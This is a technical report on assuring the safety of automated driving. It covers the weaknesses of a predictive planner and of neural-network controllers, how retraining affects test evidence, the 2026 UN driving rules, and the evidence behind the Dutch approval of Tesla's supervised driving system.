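The planner uses model predictive control, which works out the consequences of possible commands before choosing one. Every 50 milliseconds it receives a map, the state of the car and the predicted movements of nearby vehicles. A mathematical model of the car predicts where a sequence of steering and drive commands would take it over the next six seconds. An optimisation program, the solver, then searches for the sequence with the lowest total penalty. Slow progress, distance from the lane centre, closeness to obstacles and abrupt commands all add to the penalty. The path must also satisfy constraints, which include avoiding collisions and ending in a safe state such as standstill. The solver reports whether it found an optimum, found a usable path that may not be the best, proved that no path satisfies the constraints, or found no answer.

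Conrad and Schildbach examined how the operating conditions, the connected modules, the algorithm and the extreme values of its parameters could each cause problems. They found 14 functional insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions, and traced many of the insufficiencies to a particular design choice.

| Design choice | Weakness | Triggering condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of six seconds | Too short to stop from high speed | Stationary traffic just beyond the horizon | Lower maximum speed |
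| Simple tyre model | Plans a path the car cannot follow | Sudden water, ice or oil | Switch to a more accurate tyre model |
| Path must keep to a lane | Cannot swerve between lanes or onto the shoulder | Obstacle in the lane | Separate mode for avoiding obstacles |
| Ignores the vehicle behind | Hard braking causes a rear-end collision | Tailgating driver | Penalise hard braking |
| 30 milliseconds of computing time | No new path in time | Wild boar crossing the road | Allow up to 180 milliseconds and require a game fence |

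The maximum speed takes one line of arithmetic. A car that brakes with deceleration $a$ can stop within a horizon $T$ only if its speed is at most

$$v_{\max} = aT.$$

To stop within a six-second horizon, a car travelling at 130 km/h must decelerate at 6 m/s², which is achievable on dry asphalt. On a road with a friction value of 0.15, the lowest in the original specification, the car can decelerate at only about 1.5 m/s², which lowers the speed limit to 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach therefore also exclude the most slippery roads and temperatures below 4°C.

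The list of 40 triggering conditions has gaps. Sometimes the solver finds no path although one exists, and Conrad and Schildbach know of no specific condition that triggers this. One entry is simply "potentially unknown traffic scenarios or traffic signs" in other European countries. Another, the planning of unusual, illegal or dangerous manoeuvres, describes an outcome without identifying the design choice behind it. There were too many combinations of extreme parameter values, so Conrad and Schildbach propose simulating only pairs of extremes and leave those simulations to future work.

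The remedies also introduce weaknesses. To stop the planner and the steering controller from working against each other, Conrad and Schildbach keep the first four steps of the previous path, which delays every reaction by 200 milliseconds. They also add a backup planner, which creates a risk that control will switch back and forth between the two planners. Their analysis assumes a correct map, a complete list of nearby objects and reliable predictions for six seconds. In a real car, much of that information comes from learned components.

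### The same steps for a neural network

If a neural network received the same inputs and produced the same kind of six-second path, part of the analysis would still apply. The speed limit would still hold because the horizon would still be six seconds, and engineers could examine the operating conditions and connected modules as before.

The tyre model would be harder to deal with. A reviewer who reads the conventional planner's equations can see that they are wrong for a skidding car. The network has no such equations, so engineers would have to compare its paths with those of a detailed vehicle model on many kinds of road and infer where its implicit physics is wrong. They would face a similar problem with the rescue lane that German drivers must form for ambulances in a traffic jam. The conventional planner cannot form one because nobody wrote a rule for it. Engineers could check whether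 a network's training data include rescue lanes, but even if the data do, the network may not have learned the manoeuvre.

The network would also always produce a path, whereas the solver reports when no acceptable path exists. Engineers would therefore need a separate program to check each path against the constraints. They can write this checker by hand, and it may be the most valuable part of the conventional design to keep.

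Behind these steps are four assumptions:

- Engineers can list the weaknesses.
- The weaknesses are set before release.
- A condition that someone can describe triggers each weakness.
- Test evidence for one version still counts for the next.

### The case for a fixed set

A network whose weights no longer change is a fixed mathematical function, so it always issues the same command for the same image. Even the small images used by Michelmore and colleagues' steering network, with 256 levels of brightness per pixel, allow about $10^{7398}$ possible inputs, and the command for each one is fixed before the first customer drives the car. On this view, the network's weaknesses are as fixed as the planner's, but engineers don't know what they are.

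This is a strong argument. Engineers can reproduce a failure from a recording, and if every car in a fleet runs the same weights, all their driving hours are evidence about the same function. If the function were not fixed, the failure-rate posterior from BMW's framework would have no stable quantity to estimate. The argument requires testers to use the software exactly as it will run in the car. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd point out that lowering numerical precision, or removing parts of a network to fit a smaller computer, can change its performance.

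They also express the failure rate in a way that shows how much the argument covers. In simplified notation,

$$\lambda = \sum_i p(i)\,F(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the probability of meeting input $i$ in use, and $F(i)$ is 1 if the network's output for that input violates the safety requirement and 0 otherwise. Freezing the weights fixes $F$. It does not help anyone write $F$ down, and it has no effect on $p$.

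### Weaknesses that nobody has listed

With $10^{7398}$ possible images, nobody can list the failures one by one, so a useful list has to group them. The Bremen team tried to group the failures of its train detector, but many small groups could still have been missing from the list.

Weaknesses that each rarely cause a failure can together create a substantial risk. Suppose a network has 1,000 separate weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in ten million hours on average. Together they cause one failure every 10,000 hours. A 2,000-hour test has only an 18% chance of revealing any of them, and repairing one lowers the failure rate by only 0.1%. By contrast, giving the conventional planner a longer horizon would make it safer on every road at once. If a network's failures are spread this thinly, even a carefully maintained list of known weaknesses is a poor guide to the remaining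 risk.

Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, criticises safety analysis for treating its model as fixed, "a one-time artefact" based mostly on expert knowledge. Adee instead starts with a Bayesian network like BMW's, which links conditions such as rain, reflections and hidden vehicles to missed detections. A statistical hypothesis test then searches the data for conditions the experts left out. In a case study of vehicle detection by lidar, this search added traffic density to the network.

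This method is a real improvement on a list that is fixed once the experts finish it, because it does not assume that the initial list is complete and the list can keep growing after release. It still assumes that the causes can be named, since someone has to recognise "traffic density" in the flagged scenes and label the data. Adee lists rare events and the argument for completeness as limitations of the method, and in the example of 1,000 weaknesses, all of them are rare events.

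### Changes after release

A component's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives, as with low sun in the braking example, so even a complete list of its failures would not determine the rate. That mix can change after release. Suppose a frozen network misses 30% of cargo bikes with a rain cover. If these covered bikes become popular and rise from one in 100,000 encounters to one in 1,000, such misses become 100 times as frequent even though the software has not changed.

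Conventional software has this problem too. The planner is limited to German motorways partly because other countries have different signs, and Germany could introduce new ones. But a new sign is public knowledge, and engineers can look up how the planner handles it. With a new kind of bike, they would have to notice that the network needed testing, then test it to find out how well it copes.

Burton and Herd treat the safety argument as provisional instead of assuming that weaknesses are settled at release. A manufacturer starts with narrow operating conditions and collects observations from the field. If the observations support the argument's assumptions, the manufacturer can repeat the analysis and widen the conditions. If they contradict the assumptions, the manufacturer restricts the system or takes it out of service until a new argument is ready.

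The approach depends on noticing when inputs have changed. Engineers often add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but Burton and Herd doubt that anyone can easily show how well it works. To test it, engineers have to define which inputs count as unfamiliar, which requires a precise description of the familiar ones. In pedestrian detection, no such description exists, because nobody can specify everything a pedestrian might look like. Burton and Herd suggest simplifying the requirement so that the system has to detect every obstacle, human or not.

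They think a convincing argument may be possible if the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, as with the conventional planner, or if an opaque network performs a simple, well-defined task. If the environment, the task and the network are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. A neural planner for open roads would probably fall into this last group.

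A controller that adapts online is also not a fixed function. The drone in the wind tests retrained part of its controller during the flight, so its network was different by the end. If a controller updates its weights every hour, engineers can collect at most an hour of evidence on each version, and BMW's flat-prior formula then gives each new version an estimated failure rate of one per hour. Engineers can avoid this absurd result by testing the learning procedure as a whole, as the drone team did. The initial weights and the update rule together form a fixed function, but its input is the entire history of the flight up to that moment, and testers can cover far fewer histories than single images.

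### Misses without a nameable cause

When a detector misses a lorry, the cause may be low sun, an unusual background, a particular pattern of sensor noise, or something about the scene that can't be put into words. To prove that the sun was responsible, engineers would need a second image that differs only in the sunlight, which is often impossible to produce. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary, and they instead set maximum rates for dangerous patterns of error.

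A pattern matters more than a single error because a car can make up for a brief lapse by braking harder. Their main example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h. The analysis runs backwards from the collision:

1. A simple model of the car's motion shows how long braking can be interrupted. If the interruptions last less than 1.97 seconds in total, the car always stops in time. Beyond 3.57 seconds, the collision can fall into the highest severity class.
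2. The rules of the conventional software show which missed detections would cause such interruptions. The tracker, for instance, remembers an object for several frames after the detector loses it.
3. The result is a limit for the detector, stated as a number of missed frames.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the limit on consecutive missed frames with complete driving software in a detailed simulator. They suppressed detections at the worst possible moment and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames in a row, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. Their model had given a safe limit of 16, mainly because they had assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it failed to detect the obstacle. A normal stop takes 56 frames, so they set the detector's requirement as a maximum probability of missing 24 or more frames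 out of 56. The limit of 23 is slightly uncertain, since 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision probability of up to 3%.

Testers then sort recordings by vehicle type, road and weather, and measure how often the pattern occurs in each group. They can do this without explaining any of the misses, but they have to test sequences, because an average over single images can hide the danger completely. For example, two detectors might each miss 5% of frames. One misses frames at random, and the probability that it misses at least 24 of 56 is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$. The other misses one vehicle in 20 in every frame and always detects the rest, so its probability is 5%.

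This approach only partly relaxes the assumption that someone can describe each trigger. The groups still need descriptions, and if a group mixes easy and hard cases, its average rate depends on the mixture. The approach also needs conventional software after the detector, because the analysis follows errors through rules that engineers can read. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that it does not work for systems made mainly of neural networks, whose parts exchange numbers that people cannot interpret. For a network that turns images directly into steering commands, engineers could still define dangerous patterns of steering, but they could not derive a separate target for detection.

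ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), the document on AI in road vehicles, also starts from errors in a component's output. It uses the term "output insufficiency" for an output that falls short of what safety requires, so engineers can set a requirement for the output before they know why the network gets it wrong. One such requirement could be a maximum rate of missed frames. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the document gives guidance on deriving these requirements, on the quality and completeness of data, and on containing failures. Engineers then have less need to trace each weakness to a design choice, but they still have to measure the rate in tests that represent real use.

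### Evidence after retraining

When engineers change the conventional planner's horizon from six seconds to eight, they can tell which entries in the list to revisit. The speed limit rises and the solver has more to compute, but the tyre model and the lane rules do not change. Retraining a network, by contrast, can change all its weights at once, so an update meant to improve the detection of cyclists in low sun may make it worse at recognising lorries. Burton and Herd therefore ask manufacturers to show that an improvement in one property does not unacceptably degrade the others.

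How much the old tests are worth has a large effect on the risk figure. Suppose the old version drove 2,000 hours without a failure and the retrained version has driven 100. If the old hours count for nothing, BMW's flat-prior formula gives

$$\frac{1}{100} = 10^{-2} \text{ failures per hour},$$

and if they count in full, it gives

$$\frac{1}{2{,}100} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-4} \text{ failures per hour}.$$

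The two estimates differ by a factor of 21, and no test result decides between them. The table adds some positions in between.

| Treatment of the old 2,000 hours | Estimated failures per hour |
|---|---|
| They count for nothing | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| Each counts as a tenth of an hour | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| A 95% chance that they count in full, otherwise for nothing | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Each counts as half an hour | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
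| They count in full | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Before the update, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Counting the old hours in full therefore makes the new version look slightly safer than the old one, although it has had little testing. In the third row, a 5% doubt about whether the old evidence still applies doubles the estimate.

A manufacturer might base that 5% on experience. If 20 earlier updates caused no serious deterioration, the flat-prior estimate for the next one is 1/22, or 4.5%. But the manufacturer has to establish that those 20 updates were harmless, and a clean 100-hour test of each is weak evidence of that. A version that fails on average once every 200 hours, ten times the old estimated rate, still has a 61% chance of completing such a test without a failure.

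Engineers can also replay the old recordings through the new network and compare its commands with the old ones. As long as the commands barely differ, the old drive would have gone much the same way with the new software, and it seems reasonable to count those hours. Once the new network steers differently, the car would have been somewhere else, and the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen. The engineers then need a simulator or a new drive. The comparison is also less useful if they retrained the network on the same recordings.

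*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for this situation as part of a framework for deciding whether the evidence about an AI system justifies using it. Each record of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. When a component changes, the effect on the record depends on the size of the change. If a record depends critically on the model, a patch to the model calls for a review, a minor update calls for a new test, and a major change invalidates the record. While a new test is pending, the old evidence can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but it cannot justify wider use.

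Under the rules, evidence no longer carries over by default, but someone still has to decide whether a retrained network is a minor update or a major change. A few added training images can shift many weights, and the size of that shift is not a reliable measure of how much the driving has changed. A major change resets the 2,000 hours to zero, while after a minor one they still count for a while. R-BED has no rule for partial credit, and Srivastava acknowledges that it does not model the effect of many small successive patches.

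R-BED also requires every residual risk to be reported as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, never omitted as if it were zero. Srivastava demonstrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 25 forced attempts, no refund above the permitted limit went through, but the upper bound on the failure probability was 13.7%, above the 10% threshold, so the claim stayed unresolved. After 60 attempts without a failure under a new safeguard, the bound fell to 6.0% and the claim passed. There were no data on harm caused by the refund policy itself, so the record contains an abstention.

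For the retrained controller, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be 0.03 failures per hour from the new tests alone, or 0.0014 with the old hours counted in full. If neither version ever drove in snow, the entry for snow would be an abstention. A risk budget like BMW's cannot include an abstention, because it adds up numerical risks and compares the total with $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The manufacturer would have to exclude snow or collect evidence about it. R-BED also allows limited use with unresolved claims, but if the possible harm is severe or irreversible, a safeguard outside the model must block that harm, and putting fewer cars on the road does not satisfy this rule.

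Srivastava states that nobody has empirically validated any part of the framework, and that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system. An abstention also depends on someone noticing the gap. Engineers know that their cars have never driven in snow, but they would have no reason to enter an abstention for the covered cargo bikes until the first reports of cars missing them.

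## What approval of automated driving required in 2026

BMW chose to calculate residual risk in injuries per hour. Other manufacturers have to do the same only if the authorities that approve their cars require it. In 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, and the Netherlands approved a Tesla system in which a neural network drives under human supervision. Both the rules and the approval required an argument that the system is safe enough, but neither the draft UN rules nor the public accounts of the Tesla approval contain a numerical limit for residual risk.

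### The UN rules for automated driving systems

Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a republished UN News story, reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) states that the rules apply to systems at Level 3 and above, so they would cover a system like BMW's but not Tesla's, which is Level 2.

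Manufacturers have to submit a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk and that any residual risk is below that threshold. The manufacturer must also:

- run an audited safety management system that covers development, production and use on the road;
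- test on tracks, on public roads and in simulation, and show that the simulators are credible;
- monitor the cars after release, report safety-relevant events and learn from them;
- equip the cars to record safety-related driving data.

Residual risk is therefore part of the required argument, but the draft did not define how much of it is unreasonable. According to Sidley, the draft set no quantitative performance requirements, so there is nothing for a confidence level to apply to. Its requirements for driving were qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No amount of test driving can prove that a learned controller meets this requirement. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to UN session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs'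 *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The closest thing to an acceptance criterion is the requirement that the system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", as worded in Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this standard, and does not treat any single approach as better than the others.

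That freedom can change the amount of evidence considerably. BMW's example starts from an invented rate of $1.5\times10^{-7}$ severe or fatal injuries per hour for all human drivers. Suppose drunk, speeding or distracted drivers cause half of these injuries but account for only a tenth of the driving time. The rate for everyone else is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.5\times10^{-7}}{0.9} \approx 8.3\times10^{-8} \text{ per hour},$$

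and the failure-free driving needed for 95% confidence rises from 20 million hours to 36 million. An assessor would have to decide which of these drivers the manufacturer may leave out.

Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. Each country decides whether and how to write the global technical regulation into national law.

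Countries can also add stricter rules. China told the drafting group in January that its national regulation would contain more detailed provisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets separate EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer could therefore face a numerical limit in one market even though the UN draft had none.

### The evidence for Tesla's supervised system

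On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes in cities and on motorways. It did not fit the existing UN rules for driver assistance, so Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), this procedure allows new technology if the applicant demonstrates at least the level of safety that current requirements provide.

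Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents the company's evidence, describes the core of the system as a neural network that learned to imitate good human driving. Eight cameras supply its view of the road. Traficom calls it an end-to-end system, meaning it works as one unit rather than as separate functions, so engineers cannot easily set a separate target for detection.

Tesla asked for five exemptions. They allow the car to start manoeuvres by itself without requiring hands on the wheel, on motorways and on other roads, even if the system has just warned an inattentive driver. They also allow the car to accelerate sideways more strongly and, in some cases, to exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic.

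| Evidence | Result reported by Tesla | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' cars in North America | 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features | The comparison does not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or difficulty |
| 793,000 miles by engineering cars in eight European countries | No collisions due to the system's performance | At 95% confidence, the rate could be as high as one in 265,000 miles |
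| 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities | No safety-critical events, over 99% passed | At 95% confidence, up to one event in 77,000 tests, if the tests were independent |

The first row is based on by far the most driving but is the hardest to interpret. Suppose manual driving and Tesla's system are equally safe, with one collision per million miles in easy conditions and five in difficult ones. If 95% of driving with the system and 60% of manual driving take place in easy conditions, the system's rate is 1.2 collisions per million miles and the manual rate is 2.6. The system then appears to cause 54% fewer collisions although it prevents none. Tesla compares each type of road separately, but acknowledges that confounding within a road type remains possible.

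Other comparisons have had similar problems. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher, recalculated a claim that the system was "10 times safer". When he counted only airbag crashes for both groups, Teslas drove about three times as far between crashes as other vehicles. Even this comparison favours Tesla, because its cars were 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for the whole US fleet.

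The fixed-route results come closest to the conditional probabilities in Putze and colleagues' bound, because Tesla reports them for particular road features. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed roughly 77, and a hazard analyst would want to know what happened in those failures. It is also doubtful that the tests were independent if the cars drove through the same roundabouts repeatedly.

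RDW checked these figures. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 3,000 hours of testing over 18 months, including over 1,000 test runs, and the use of data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and compared European test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system. RDW published neither the collision rates from this comparison nor a confidence level, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla had asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

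RDW's published conclusion weakened slightly between April and June, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" to "at least as safe". Both statements compare the system with other assistance systems, so neither shows that it is safer than an attentive driver without one.

### How much of the safety comes from the driver

Traficom describes monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's "primary means of risk management". Tesla similarly argues that the system does not have to perform flawlessly to be safe, because the car monitors the driver and the driver can correct the system's mistakes. Much of the argument therefore depends on controllability, as the term is used in the ISO 21448 formula.

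An assessor therefore cannot work out the learned controller's failure rate from collisions alone. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error every 2,000 kilometres, and trained test drivers fail to correct one in 1,000. The car then has one collision per 2 million kilometres, and a 53% chance of completing Tesla's 793,000 European test miles without one. If ordinary customers fail to correct one error in 100, the same software causes a collision every 200,000 kilometres. These error and correction rates are invented, but they show why the assessor needs the number of interventions as well as collisions, and evidence about how customers behave after months of use.

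As evidence of driver attention, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. This figure is useful only if the monitor is good at recognising inattention, because a distracted driver it misses counts as attentive. As with the insulin controller's risk score, the test result comes partly from the system being tested. The North American cars also used a different version of the monitor from the one in Europe.

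Traficom had further doubts in June about whether drivers could intervene in time. A driver with hands off the wheel must first grasp it, possibly while it is turning, and the system can make a sudden mistake faster than a person can react. The agency was also examining driving on slippery roads and overtaking on roads with bends and hills. It still viewed the system positively overall and said that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver.

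### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW nine questions in April and then wrote to the European Commission. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) cites research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, which are compulsory in new European cars. It also cites two NHTSA investigations, one into failures to detect or warn of degraded cameras, for instance in glare, and one into traffic violations such as running red lights. A US accident inquiry had just concluded that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

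RDW had already stressed in its April statement that the European and American software differ, so US results do not transfer directly. This difference is a fair reason not to count American failures against the European version, but it equally weakens the North American collision rates as evidence in Tesla's application. The fixed-route results on Tesla's dashboard partly answer ETSC's questions about testing at night and in other countries, since they cover six cities and separate day from night. RDW's June explanation does not give the reaction times that ETSC had also requested for drivers with their hands off the wheel.

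After a Reuters report on Tesla's statistics, the Dutch transport minister denied that RDW had based its approval on them (Sterling, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*). RDW said only that it did not rely *solely* on information from the manufacturer. It also increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

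If every severe injury counted as a relevant incident and the system was always on, 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident would mean a severe injury rate of at most one per 8 million kilometres, at 95% confidence. At an average of 50 km/h, this is about $6\times10^{-6}$ per hour, about 40 times the invented limit in BMW's example. RDW's explanation does not define "relevant" or state what share of the distance was driven with the system on.

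ETSC also objects to the procedure because an EU authorisation under Article 39 would oblige the Commission to begin adapting the general rules, so a closed committee's vote on one product would shape the requirements for every manufacturer. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch approval by late November. RDW had meanwhile approved reducing how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*.

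### Functional-safety guidance for AI

Outside the car industry, the main guidance on using AI in a safety function is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it informs engineers without setting requirements. According to its introduction, if science explains how a function's inputs determine its output, engineers can build a transparent model and demonstrate that it meets functional-safety requirements. But AI is often used because no such explanation exists, as with recognising a pedestrian in an image.

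The report identifies several difficulties with verification, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and drift over time. It also covers how data distributions relate to the hazard analysis, where a change such as an increase in covered cargo bikes would matter. It lists possible safeguards, including a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, mechanisms for switching away from the AI component, redundancy and statistical evaluation.

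ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 22440 is to follow. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains application examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, so at that point the examples could still change and manufacturers had no final text to cite.

### Where a posterior-based figure could go

Under Article 39, a failure-rate posterior could directly express the claim of equivalent safety. Suppose comparable assistance systems have one collision per million kilometres, and the new system completes 1.28 million kilometres, roughly the distance in Tesla's European test, without one. With BMW's flat prior, the probability that the new system has a lower rate is

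$$1 - e^{-1.28} \approx 72\%.$$

Reaching 95% would take 3 million kilometres. No public document on the approval states which probability would be enough, so an assessor would have to choose one as well as check the calculation.

| Route | Use of the figure | What the assessor would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Support a claim about residual risk in the safety case | The choice of human benchmark, the credibility of the simulator and the match between tests and permitted driving conditions |
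| Article 39 | Compare the new system with ones that meet existing rules | The conditions in which each group of cars drove, and how often drivers intervened |
| TR 5469 | Estimate a component's failure rate, or set a threshold for switching to a backup | The definition of failure, the prior, shared weaknesses between channels and the failures that the alarm misses |

A weight posterior could contribute to the alarm in the last row if independent tests showed that its spread predicts failures. It could also generate the commands in a simulation for a UN safety case, but the safety case would still need a count of collisions.

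Each figure would also apply to only one version of the software. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again before a controlled update. The summary does not specify how much of the old evidence may be reused, so an assessor would face the same choice as in the retraining example.
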